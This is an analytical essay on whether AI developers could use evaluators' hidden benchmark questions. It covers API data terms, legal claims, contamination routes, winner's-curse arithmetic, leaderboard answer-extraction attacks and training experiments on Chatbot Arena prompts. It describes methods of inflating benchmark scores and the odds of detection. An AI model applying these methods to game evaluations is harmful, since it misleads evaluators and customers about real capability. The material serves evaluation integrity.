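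An older OpenAI document, the *Data Processing Addendum* (2024), covers personal data. It allows the company to process that data for "insights, reporting, analytics" as part of its service to the customer. A mathematics problem normally contains no personal data, so the addendum neither protects a typical hidden question nor gives OpenAI any extra right to use it.

Google's promise for the paid Gemini API is the widest of the three. Google promises not to use prompts or responses "to improve our products", which would cover choosing between model versions. It also limits use of the abuse log to policy enforcement. The general promise on Google Cloud is narrower. *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* rules out using customer data to "train or fine-tune" models without permission, though it separately restricts the use of abuse logs to safety and compliance.

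An evaluator who wants protection against all these uses should ask the developer to promise not to use the questions, or anything staff learn from them, to develop, select or evaluate its models. None of the standard promises includes this commitment. How much protection it would give in a dispute is a legal question, but it would at least prevent honest misunderstandings about what the developer has agreed to.

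Access controls may protect hidden test questions as much as the contract terms do. The staff who assemble training data and track benchmark scores would gain most from reading the questions. If only a few safety reviewers can open the logs, the training and benchmark staff cannot see the questions to imitate them, even if the contract would allow it.

### How evaluators can give permission by accident

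Some permissions depend on what the evaluator does, and the easiest to grant by accident is permission to use feedback. Anthropic's commercial terms let it use a customer's feedback about its services without any obligation to the customer. An evaluator who reports a bug and includes confidential test questions that the model got wrong has sent both feedback and confidential material, and the terms do not settle whether the feedback rule or the confidentiality rule applies. It is safer to describe the failure without including the questions.

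Google's AI Studio, a website for trying out Gemini models, sometimes shows two answers side by side and asks which is better. Users can skip the vote, but if they vote, Google records all the prompts and responses in that conversation and may use them to develop its products.

Opting in to a data-sharing programme is a more deliberate choice, but one person may make it for everyone else. Anthropic's Development Partner Program lets the company train on whatever the customer submits, and a colleague could have turned on the setting months before the test for an unrelated project. Google's Contributor Tier, described in *Data logging and sharing*, takes up to 50 percent off the price of certain models in return for the same right to use the data. A nonprofit with a $10,000 bill for a long agent test could save up to $5,000 this way, but it would give Google the whole test.

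Google has also turned on separate logging by default for projects created since 26 October 2026. These logs are for the customer's own use, and Google does not train on them by default. The risk comes when an evaluator saves some of them as a dataset, perhaps to study the model's mistakes, because Google invites customers to share datasets for training. Customers can opt out while creating a dataset. Saved datasets also have no expiry date, whereas the logs last at most 55 days.

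Buying access to a covered Claude model through Google Cloud does not keep an evaluator's questions away from Anthropic. Anthropic states that stored data stays in Google's cloud, but Google Cloud requires customers of Fable 5 to turn on sharing with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. These statements can both be true if Anthropic examines the data inside Google's cloud. Google's authorised employees may also look at flagged prompts, so the evaluator exposes its questions to two companies instead of one.

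A zero-retention agreement also does not carry over from one seller to another. Google Cloud sells OpenAI's main models and by default keeps their prompts and responses for up to 30 days, even if OpenAI has approved the evaluator for zero retention on its own API. The evaluator has to apply again through Google, name the projects it wants covered and wait for OpenAI to agree.

### Which promises an outsider can check

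Customers can check some settings themselves. Once Google Cloud has turned on zero retention for an OpenAI model, the model's page shows a banner reading "Zero Data Retention active". Customers can also run short commands to see whether Google is caching prompts and to turn caching off. OpenAI shows approved customers their retention setting for each project. Evaluators can use these checks to catch their own mistakes, such as running the test from the wrong project, but like Microsoft's logging setting, the checks confirm only how the account is configured.

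The wording of these pages is public, but it changes. In July, the help article on covered models referred readers to a technical white paper on the threats to stored data and the controls against them. The current version omits that reference and includes a new paragraph about customers who qualify for zero retention. Anthropic's commercial terms rule out retroactive changes, so an evaluator should save a copy of every relevant page on the day of the test. Without those copies, the evaluator may struggle to show later what the company had promised.

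Deletion is much harder to verify, because the evaluator has only Anthropic's word that it has deleted the questions, even where it agrees to do so. Anthropic's commercial terms oblige it to destroy confidential information promptly when the customer asks, except for backups and anything the law requires it to keep. For a covered model, Anthropic's right to retain data probably overrides this duty, because the service-specific terms prevail in a conflict.

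Storage under the customer's control offers better evidence. With EFS or Private Safety Processing, the evaluator can check its own cloud account for the records the system has written and read the cloud provider's log of who fetched them. An evaluator that holds the only key can also withdraw it. Tetali argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that such designs give stronger, auditable guarantees than policy alone. He leads the OpenAI team that builds them, so he has an interest in the claim, but his reasoning holds for the stored copy. It does not extend to processing, when the developer's servers could in principle make another copy.

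Customers cannot check whether a developer keeps its promise not to train on their data, or its wider promises not to use the data to improve products or for other purposes. The closest check available is a record of who opened the stored text. Anthropic offers eligible organisations "access transparency audit logs", which should let them see when its staff have read their data. If an evaluator obtained these logs and found no entries, it would have some reason to think that nobody had read its questions and imitated them. It would learn less about copying by automated processes.

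## What the law adds to those terms

An evaluator who cannot check whether a developer keeps its promise may want the law to punish a broken one. Much of the law on stored data protects people, so it does not cover a test question about a draining tank. The evaluator needs a law that protects a question because it is secret, because someone wrote it, or because a company promised not to use it.

### Privacy law and exam questions

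The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, does not apply to the tank question because it covers only personal data, meaning information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Two of its rules would suit evaluators if it did apply. A company must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not reuse it in ways incompatible with them. It must also keep the data in identifiable form no longer than those purposes require.

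The EU's Court of Justice ruled on almost exactly this point in 2017. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland who had failed an exam, asked to see his script. The court held that his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data, but that the exam questions as such were not.

Some hidden tests contain personal data, such as a medical benchmark built from real patients' notes. The GDPR would restrict what the developer could do with those questions, but the rights would belong mainly to the patients. An archived version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* treats a commercial customer as the "controller" of any personal data in its prompts, meaning the customer decides why and how the data is used and is responsible for it. An evaluator who added real people's details to a test to gain legal protection would therefore mostly take on more legal duties.

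### Secrets, contracts and copyright

Trade-secret law fits hidden questions much better. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information qualifies as a trade secret if it has economic value because others do not know it and its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets has a similar test. Economic value should be fairly easy to show, since OpenAI paid for 300 FrontierMath problems and a hidden benchmark loses most of its worth when it leaks.

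It is harder to say whether the evaluator took reasonable measures to protect its questions, because it sent all of them to the company it now accuses. Sharing a secret doesn't destroy it if the recipient has a duty to protect it, but the US Supreme Court explained in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that an owner loses its rights by disclosing the secret to people who have no such duty. The answer depends on the terms under which the evaluator sent the questions. Anthropic's commercial terms treat prompts as confidential, so the evaluator has a respectable argument even without a special agreement. It has almost no argument if it used a free Gemini account, because those terms are permissive.

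Evaluators usually send the same questions to several developers, and sending them to even one without adequate protection could weaken a trade-secret claim against all of them. If a colleague ran the full set once through a free account, a rival developer accused of misuse could argue that the questions were already no longer secret. A developer might also cite ARC Prize's public statement that it expects some leakage against it, but the law requires only reasonable protection, and ARC Prize's zero-retention agreements are strong evidence of care. Courts do not appear to have ruled on these issues for an AI benchmark.

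If the questions qualify as trade secrets, the law restricts more than a ban on training does. American courts tend to interpret "use" of a secret broadly, to include most ways of exploiting it for gain. That would probably include choosing between candidate models by their scores on stored questions, or writing imitations after reading them.

A contract claim doesn't require the questions to be secret or valuable. The evaluator only has to show that the developer did something it had promised not to do. The evaluator may recover little, though, because contract damages compensate for loss, and business software contracts often cap them at the fees the customer paid over the previous year. It helps to check whether the cap has an exception for breaches of confidentiality.

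Copyright may also help, because written questions are literary works. In 1986 a US appeals court largely upheld an order stopping the Princeton Review, a test-preparation company, from copying SAT questions. But copyright protects wording, not ideas, so a developer that rewrote the leaking tank question to be about a leaking boat would probably not infringe. The tank question may also be too short and functional to have much protection. In 2025, US trial judges disagreed about when developers may lawfully train a model on copyrighted text without permission.

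### Broken promises to customers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices whether or not they involve personal data. In January 2024 it published a warning to companies that sell access to AI models. According to Inside Global Tech (2024), the warning covered businesses that use a model through an API as well as individual users, and companies could face enforcement for misrepresenting how they use customer data or omitting important facts. Hunton, a law firm, noted that promises in promotional materials count as well as those in terms of service. The warning would cover statements like Anthropic's launch promise to use stored data only for safety.

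A month later the FTC warned companies about changing their terms after collecting data. It wrote that a business cannot "unilaterally renege on those commitments after collecting users' data", as quoted in Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024). The agency had already accused the genetic-testing company 1Health of widening its data-sharing policy without telling customers. By the same reasoning, a developer that stored an evaluator's questions under a no-training promise could not later change the promise and train on those questions.

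The FTC's strongest remedy, much harsher than a fine, is to order a company to delete its models. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete face-recognition models it had built from users' photos. It is hard to imagine the FTC giving a leading AI developer the same order over a few hundred test questions.

The agency made those statements under its previous leadership. The commissioners who took over in 2025 have been more reluctant to burden AI companies, and that December they cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing tool, saying it held back innovation. But they still bring cases over false claims about AI products. The ban on deception was written by Congress, so it applies regardless of the agency's blog posts. An evaluator cannot sue under the FTC Act, however, and would have to persuade the agency to take up its complaint. California's Unfair Competition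 Law does allow private suits by anyone who lost money or property through an unlawful or deceptive practice. Courts can issue injunctions and order the return of money under that law, but they cannot award damages.

### Would a training-data summary reveal it?

All of these claims require the evaluator to find out what happened, and two newer laws make developers publish information about their training data. The EU's AI Act requires a public summary from anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers every stage of training and has an entry for user data. The developer must tick yes or no for whether it trained on users' interactions with the model and for whether it trained on data from its other products. If it used data from other products, it describes those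 products in general terms.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows how little an evaluator can learn from such a form. OpenAI ticked "no" for training on interactions with the model itself, but it dated the form the day before the model's release, when the public could not yet use the model. It ticked "yes" for interactions with other products and named ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, as examples. That answer would be the same whether OpenAI had trained on one conversation or a billion, and whether or not someone had wrongly added API prompts to the data.

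| What the developer did with a hidden question | What its EU summary would show |
|---|---|
| Trained on it after a researcher typed it into a consumer app | "Yes" to user data, with the app perhaps named |
| Trained on it after it arrived through the API, against the terms | Probably the same "yes" |
| Wrote or generated similar tasks and trained on those | Synthetic data, or data made by staff and vendors |
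| Used it to choose between finished models | Nothing |

Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, gives chats with the Gemini apps as its example of user data. It doesn't mention prompts from free API accounts, so someone who ran a test through such an account couldn't tell from the summary whether Google had trained on it.

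This vagueness is partly deliberate. The Commission chose not to require details of individual works because it wanted to protect trade secrets. Its AI Office, which enforces the rule, does not check whether a developer used particular content. The notice encourages developers to answer rightsholders who ask whether they scraped a particular website, but has no similar provision for customers who ask about their prompts.

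The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and can fine a company up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Many developers were not ready. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group at Trinity College Dublin, complained in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that the summaries were hard to find and vaguely worded. By early December, the lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries, with another 46 apparently missing. The lab graded GPT-6 Astra's summary C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, and noted that the AI Office was investigating compliance. Even if developers filed the missing summaries, the form would still have no question about evaluators.

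California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires only a high-level summary of training data. The summary must cover "the sources or owners of the datasets" used in development, according to FindLaw's copy of the statute, so an evaluator could argue that a developer which trained on its test should name it as the owner. But developers have interpreted the requirement loosely. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all its systems in a few paragraphs and refers to information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". That phrase would cover an evaluator's prompts without naming the evaluator.

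AB 2013 also has no penalties of its own (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*), so the state would probably have to enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law. Elon Musk's xAI is challenging AB 2013 as compelled speech and a threat to trade secrets. A trial judge refused to block the law in March 2026. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not ruled by the end of that month. Developers have to comply in the meantime.

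### When a court orders the logs kept

The law can also prevent a developer from deleting questions it had promised to delete. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and in May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The publishers wanted to look for copies of their articles in ChatGPT's answers.

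According to OpenAI, the order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and API customers without a zero-retention agreement. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with such an agreement, for whom OpenAI had no logs to preserve. If an evaluator sent a hidden test through the ordinary API that June, expecting deletion within 30 days, OpenAI would therefore have stored it for much longer. OpenAI said it kept the data separately and let only a small legal and security team open it. The order did not permit anyone to train on the questions.

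OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that the court approved in October. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved and continue preserving logs from certain accounts that the publishers had identified. The court later ordered it to give the publishers' side 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, a step that does not hide test questions. The sample was small compared with all of ChatGPT's traffic, so it probably didn't include any given benchmark, but evaluators who had typed questions into the website could not have prevented those questions from being included.

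The episode supports ARC Prize's preference for deletion over a promise not to misuse stored text. The company may intend to keep both promises, but a court can order it to keep prompts past their scheduled deletion, though not prompts it never stored. Storage in the customer's own account would also make such an order harder to apply, though a court could order the customer to preserve the records instead.

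### Rules for frontier developers

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI does address evaluators' questions directly. Companies can sign this voluntary code to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, developers of the most powerful models should give some independent evaluators free access to study "systemic risks" such as help with biological weapons. Developers may use the test results only to assess or reduce such risks, and may not train on the inputs or outputs without the evaluators' permission.

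The first of those limits is unusually useful because it would also bar developers from choosing a model by its score on the stored questions. But the protection covers only access granted under that part of the code. It would probably not cover a university that pays for its own reasoning test, or ARC Prize's puzzles, which measure ability. An evaluator who suspected a breach could complain to the AI Office but could not sue under the code.

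American state laws on frontier AI offer less. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is broadly similar. Neither gives evaluators rights over their test material. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer might break it by citing a good result on a hidden safety test that it knew was contaminated. Only the state's attorney general could enforce that ban, and it would not cover an inflated mathematics score. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but its protection is tied to catastrophic dangers and breaches of the law itself, so an employee who saw a mathematics benchmark in the training data would have little protection.

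### A claim over 120 tasks

Suppose an American nonprofit has written 120 hidden programming tasks at a cost of $600 each. It runs them through a developer's paid API under the standard terms, which forbid training and treat prompts as confidential, and pays $900 in fees. The developer's model solves 48 of them. Six months later its next model solves 84, and the nonprofit suspects that the developer used the tasks. It could consider four claims:

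| Claim | What the nonprofit must prove | What it could recover |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | The terms barred the use, and the use happened | Its loss, possibly capped at $900 |
| Trade secrets | The tasks were secret and valuable, it protected them reasonably, and the developer used them without consent | Its loss and the developer's gain, or a reasonable royalty, with extra damages for wilful misuse |
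| Copyright | The developer unlawfully copied the tasks' wording | Its loss and the developer's related profits, or a sum set by statute |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | An unlawful or deceptive practice cost it money or property | A court order, and perhaps its fees back |

The trade-secret claim is worth the most. Replacing the tasks would cost 120 × $600 = $72,000. If the misuse was wilful, the court could add up to twice that amount, for a total of up to $216,000. The nonprofit could also ask for the developer's gain, but it would have to estimate what a higher score on one benchmark was worth. Copyright law allows up to $150,000 per work for wilful copying, but a court might well count the 120 tasks as a single work. The nonprofit would also need to have registered the tasks before the copying began. Registration normally involves giving the US Copyright Office a copy, so the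 nonprofit would have to ask permission to black out the questions.

Proving misuse is the larger problem. A rise from 40 to 70 percent does not by itself point to misuse. A US federal court will dismiss a complaint that doesn't contain enough facts to make misuse plausible, and the nonprofit normally gets access to the developer's internal documents only if its complaint survives that test. It would need more specific evidence, such as an employee's account or a model that reproduces an unpublished task.

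The nonprofit may also be too late to get the original log, which the developer will probably have deleted after 30 days, five months before the new model appeared. Copies in a training dataset could survive much longer. A company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence, so the nonprofit should write to the developer as soon as it has real grounds for suspicion. Even with good evidence, a trade-secret case against a large company could easily cost more than $216,000.

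The nonprofit would have been in a stronger position if it had negotiated before sending the tasks. A contract can set a reasonable sum in advance for any misuse, which avoids a dispute over what a benchmark score is worth. It can also let an independent auditor search the developer's training data for the tasks, so the nonprofit doesn't have to rely on a suspicious score as evidence in a lawsuit. A small evaluator may have trouble getting either clause, but a developer that wants to cite a well-known benchmark on its release page has a reason to agree.

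## How seen questions could raise a score, and whether it would pay

If the nonprofit with 120 hidden programming tasks suspected misuse, it would have to show how the developer had used the tasks in its log to build or choose the new model. There are five plausible routes:

| Route | What the log must contain | Who must act | Promise it would break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental inclusion in training data | The questions | Nobody deliberately, only software that collects the wrong text | No training |
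| Training on the items | The questions, with answers from the log or elsewhere | Someone with access to the log and someone who assembles training data | No training, confidentiality |
| Writing similar tasks | Enough questions to show a pattern | One reader of the log and a team of task writers | Confidentiality, and any promise not to "improve" models with the data |
| Choosing between versions | Enough questions for a usable test, with a way to mark them | Staff who run internal tests | Confidentiality, and perhaps a promise not to "improve" |
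| Studying failures | The questions and the model's answers | A researcher who plans the next round of training | Confidentiality, and any promise not to "improve" |

Accidental inclusion in training data is the only route that doesn't require anyone to decide to use the questions. Some developers already have software that moves customers' text into training data. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes Anthropic's statement that it trained its Claude 4 models partly on data from users who had opted in. If an account or folder were mislabelled, such software could add an evaluator's prompts to the training data too.

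The filters that developers use to select good text could make such an accident worse. *Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a suite of open French-English models, found exact copies of 24 percent of the questions in MMLU, a public multiple-choice test, in the training data of the open model OLMo 2, up from 1 percent for its predecessor. The paper tested whether filtering could explain the increase by hiding 35 benchmark questions, with solutions, among 99,965 web documents and ranking everything with four filters. The filter used for OLMo 2 put every hidden question from MMLU and from a school mathematics test in the top 5 percent. A developer that kept only the top 5 percent would make those questions about 20 times as common in its data. The experiment used web pages, and a company may filter its logs differently, but an answered test question looks much the same in a log as on a web page.

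Deliberate training on the items takes more people. Someone has to extract the questions, someone has to find the answers, and whoever assembles the training data must accept a dataset of unexplained origin. Writing similar tasks is easier to hide, because none of the evaluator's words enter the training data and the task writers don't need to know where the idea came from. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues that training on examples chosen to closely resemble a test has effects similar to memorisation.

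Studying failures is the use of seen questions closest to ordinary engineering. If a developer sees in the log that its model keeps confusing litres with gallons, it can buy training data on units, and the next model will handle units better. Much of the gain in score may then reflect general improvement, even though the developer used confidential material to find the weakness. Evaluators who publish results by topic reveal some of the same information.

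### Supplying the missing answers

A developer can train on the items, choose between model versions and study failures much more effectively with the correct answers, which the evaluator normally keeps private. The developer could pay experts to write its own answer key. If each of the nonprofit's 120 tasks took a specialist three hours at $150 an hour, the full key would cost 120 × 3 × $150 = $54,000. For research-level mathematics, the shortage of qualified experts may be a bigger obstacle than the price.

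Using a stronger model to answer the questions would be cheaper. The developer may have one that it hasn't released, or it can let the tested model try each question many times and take the most common answer. But the tested model's most common answer will mostly be correct on questions it already gets right, and training on those adds little. Programming tasks are a partial exception, because the developer can run each attempted solution and see whether it works.

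Interactive tasks need less of this work, because the log of a won game already includes the winning moves. Logs of lost games also help, because the feedback shows what each move does. With enough of these logs, a developer could work out the rules and build a copy of the game for its model to practise on.

### How large the gain could be

Suppose a model solves 60 percent of the nonprofit's tasks. Its successor has learned a quarter of them well enough to solve 95 percent of that quarter, and is no better at the rest. Its score will be

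0.25 × 95 + 0.75 × 60 = 68.75 percent.

The score has risen by 8.75 points, although the model would still solve only 60 percent of fresh tasks. The gain equals the share of the test the model has learned, multiplied by its improvement on that share. The same leak would add only 1.25 points for a model that started at 90 percent, and more than 21 for one at 10 percent. Leaks can therefore inflate scores most on hard new benchmarks, though the answers to these are also the hardest to obtain. The calculation assumes that the learned quarter was as difficult as the rest. If the developer could find answers only to tasks its model already solved, it would gain almost nothing.

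Choosing between versions can produce a gain of similar size without teaching the model anything. A model with a true success rate of 60 percent will rarely score exactly 60 percent on 120 tasks. The standard error, which measures the typical size of the chance variation, is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 120) ≈ 0.045,

or about 4.5 points. If a developer has ten equally able versions whose luck is independent, the best score will on average be 1.54 standard errors above the true rate. That is about 7 points, so the winner can be expected to score about 67 percent. On fresh tasks it would average 60 percent again. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes a correction that keeps the evidence used for choosing a system separate from the evidence used for scoring it.

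The gain would probably be smaller than 7 points. Versions of one model tend to fail the same tasks, and if their scores had a correlation of 0.75, the expected gain would halve to about 3.5 points. Some of that gain would also come from luck in a single run, because models generate text partly at random, and it would disappear when the evaluator ran the test again. But real versions differ in ability, so the top scorer is often slightly better than the others and would keep that part of its lead.

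Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect with 36,000 small models. For each of eight model designs on each of five benchmarks, they picked the best of 30 training settings, once by test score and once by score on separate data, and repeated this 30 times. Choosing by test score inflated scores on every benchmark, but the effect was mild compared with other sources of chance variation, and in many cases both methods picked the same model. When all the designs had this advantage, their ranking barely changed. A developer with stored questions might be the only one with the advantage, and Fregonara and colleagues call such a comparison unfair.

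### What theory says about using a test repeatedly

*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) began a line of theory about repeatedly analysing the same data. If a developer fixes k models before seeing any results and tests them all on n questions, the largest error in their scores is roughly proportional to √(log k / n), which grows very slowly as k increases. If the developer instead uses earlier scores to design each new model, the error can grow roughly in proportion to √(k / n).

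A year later the same group showed the danger with random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015). They generated 20,000 examples with 10,000 random attributes each and labelled them at random, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50 percent. They split the examples into a training set and a holdout, then built a classifier from 500 attributes that happened to match the labels in both. It scored over 63 percent on the holdout.

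Their remedy, Thresholdout, limits what an analyst can learn from each look at the holdout. It computes the same measure on the training data and the holdout, then compares the results. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that they are close. Otherwise, the analyst gets the holdout result with random noise added.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) applies a similar idea to machine-learning competition leaderboards. Its method publishes a new score, rounded to a multiple of a set margin, only if the score beats the entrant's previous best by that margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so entrants learn nothing from small, lucky improvements. With a margin of 5 points and a previous best of 60, a score of 63 would appear as 60 and a score of 66 as 65.

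An entrant in such a competition, like a developer with a log, has the questions but not the answer key. Blum and Hardt describe how an entrant could extract the key from the scores. For yes-or-no questions, the entrant submits many random answer sheets, keeps those that score above half, and answers each question by majority vote among them. Each sheet kept agrees with the key slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. In a simulation with 4,000 questions, this attack badly inflated the score on an ordinary leaderboard but barely affected the Ladder.

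The attack is impractical against most tests of commercial models, because an evaluator would notice hundreds of nonsense entries. Many tests also allow more than two answers to each question, and *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites research showing this can limit how far reuse inflates a score. Ordinary reuse has done less harm than the worst-case theory allows. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) cites a review of more than a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle that found little evidence of severe overfitting. Blum and Hardt attribute the limited harm to people responding only to clear improvements, which in effect follows the Ladder's rule.

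This protection weakens when evaluators publish separate scores for areas such as mathematics, coding and safety, because many more entries can then be the best at something. Allouah and Duchi attacked copies of four language-model benchmarks and compared the scores on reused and held-out questions. At the 90th percentile of trials, a bad case, the gap averaged 8.4 points when the leaderboard gave detailed results for each task and 4.1 points when it announced only new overall records. Their attacks used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, far more than any developer gets from an official test. Extra accounts also help an attacker. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the amount of test data that guarantees the Ladder's accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts one entrant holds.

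All this theory assumes that the evaluator controls the scoring. A developer that has stored the questions and paid for the answers can score as many versions of its model as it likes on its own machines, and the Ladder can't limit that. In the competitions that Blum and Hardt studied, the organisers published the test questions and withheld only the answers. Limiting feedback therefore protects the answer key, so it helps a hidden benchmark only while the developer can't produce its own key.

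### What a higher score is worth

A good score is especially useful when a company releases a model or tries to raise money. ARC Prize says organisations have been eager to announce their scores at product launches and even when raising funds for young start-ups.

Investment analysts also use benchmark scores. In a note written before Anthropic's stock-market listing, the financial-data company PitchBook (2026) gave Anthropic 9.0 for the durability of its competitive advantage. It cited Claude Opus 4.8's 10.6-point lead over GPT-5.5 on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro. A gain of 8.75 points would have closed most of that gap.

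The effect on customers is less clear. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) notes that leaderboard rank correlates with commercial adoption, but a better model would tend to do well in both. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* reports a 2026 survey of 820 AI platform decision-makers, whose leading measures of success were productivity (55 percent) and lower costs (51 percent). Buyers apply those measures to a model they already have, and a benchmark score may still influence which models they try.

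*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into a computer simulation of developers, customers, investors and the media. Published scores influence which model a simulated customer adopts, but the model's real abilities determine whether the customer is satisfied. A developer with an inflated score could therefore win customers it would struggle to keep. This is one of the simulation's assumptions, so it isn't evidence about real customers.

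A gain on one benchmark also counts for less in a combined ranking. If an index gives ten tests equal weight, an extra 8.75 points on one of them raises the index by less than 0.9 points.

### What the developer would risk

Misuse pays only if G > C + qL, where G is the value of the higher score, C is the cost of extracting and answering the questions, q is the probability of discovery and L is the resulting loss. Suppose the higher score is worth $3 million, the work costs $100,000 and discovery would cost $300 million. Misuse would pay only if the probability of discovery were below about 1 percent.

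The figures are invented, but L could easily be much larger than the damages a court would award to a small nonprofit. Banks and hospitals send confidential documents to the same servers under similar promises. If a developer broke its promise not to use an evaluator's questions, those customers could reasonably wonder what it had done with their documents. Evaluators could also refuse to test the developer's models. Truong and colleagues report that Scale AI, a data-labelling company, bars models from its private leaderboards if they may have seen the prompts.

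Employees can expose misuse. *The Benchmark Trap* quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. His remark shows that a senior insider may talk publicly about fudged results, though it did not concern customer data.

Fresh tests are another way, but they are less reliable when they have few tasks. Suppose the model from the first calculation scores 68.75 percent on the old 120 tasks and 60 percent on 120 new ones. The standard error of the difference is about 6 points, so the 8.75-point gap could easily be chance. With 240 tasks in each set, the same gap would be about two standard errors, which would be suspicious but not conclusive.

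The developer would also damage its own measurements. Companies use test scores to decide which training methods work, and a researcher who didn't know about the leak might credit a new method with a gain that came from memorised questions. The developer could avoid this by keeping a clean test for internal use, but then more employees would have to know why the leaked test was unreliable.

### What the log adds to public samples

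Hidden questions add less to a model's score if the developer has already trained it on imitations of the public samples, which no promise forbids. Suppose this training raises the score from 60 to 68 percent across the whole test. Raising accuracy to 95 percent on a quarter of the hidden questions by learning them would then add 0.25 × (95 − 68) = 6.75 points, compared with 8.75 without the earlier training.

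The log still contains the exact questions, which are valuable if the evaluator plans to reuse them. It also shows how the hidden questions differ from the samples. An evaluator may leave some types of task out of the samples to test how a model handles unfamiliar work, and a reader of the log could spoil that test without copying any questions. Truong and colleagues discuss economic research in which people spread their effort across a test when they don't know how much each part counts. A log would weaken this effect by showing how often each topic comes up, although it wouldn't reveal the weights.

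A log is much less useful if the samples are representative and the evaluator writes new questions for every test, because the log is then little more than a larger set of samples.

### Would a developer bother?

Deliberately stealing questions looks like a poor use of a company's money. The $54,000 that would buy answers to the nonprofit's 120 tasks would also buy 90 new tasks at $600 each, which the developer could use as often as it liked without breaking a promise. The developer could also try to influence which tests people use. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) presents an economic model in which companies have more incentive to steer benchmarks towards their own strengths as scores become more important. And a developer that deletes its logs after 30 days would have to copy the questions before it knew whether its next model would score well without them.

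This argument treats the company as one careful decision-maker. But a team whose reputation depends on a launch score would get much of the benefit of cheating, while the company would bear most of the loss. A small amount of misuse would also be hard to detect. In *Gaperon*'s model of competing developers, the probability of detection rises gradually with the amount of contamination. The researchers think there is probably a level of contamination at which a developer gains no advantage from cleaning its data.

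They faced this choice themselves and decided not to remove benchmark questions from their training data, partly because they would be comparing their models with others whose developers had not removed them thoroughly. They didn't have to steal anything, because the questions were already in the data. A developer whose software had accidentally collected an evaluator's prompts could also have test questions in its data already, and might never look for them.

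Deliberate training on stored questions therefore seems unlikely at a company that restricts access to its logs and has promised not to train on them. It is easier to believe that the questions could enter the training data by accident, or that a researcher could read failed answers while planning the next dataset, because neither requires a conspiracy or a large reward.

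## Experiments that measure the gain from seen test material

Outsiders can't see whether a company trains on stored prompts, but researchers can deliberately add test material to a model's training data and measure how much its score rises. The experiment most like the situation of a developer that holds customers' prompts used data from Chatbot Arena.

### Training on Chatbot Arena's prompts

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A developer that runs its model on its own servers receives every prompt the model answers, just as it would receive the questions in a hidden benchmark. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4 percent of the site's data and Google 19.2 percent, or about a million prompts each. Together, 83 models with downloadable weights had received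 29.7 percent.

Most of these researchers worked at Cohere, a developer whose own models compete on Chatbot Arena. They fine-tuned three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion weights, training them further on example prompts and answers. The copies differed only in how much of this material came from Chatbot Arena. The rest was Cohere's own mixture of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. They trained each copy on about 166,000 examples (1,300 steps with batches of 128), so the copy with 30 percent Arena data received roughly 50,000 examples from the site.

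The researchers then tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts that the site's organisers had selected from users' submissions. GPT-4o judged each answer against one from Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model of similar size. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a public multiple-choice test, to see whether any improvement extended beyond the Arena.

| Share of training data from Chatbot Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
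|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 26.4 points, a relative gain of 112 percent according to the paper. Most of the rise came with the first 30 percent of Arena data. The researchers had not tuned the training settings to increase the gain.

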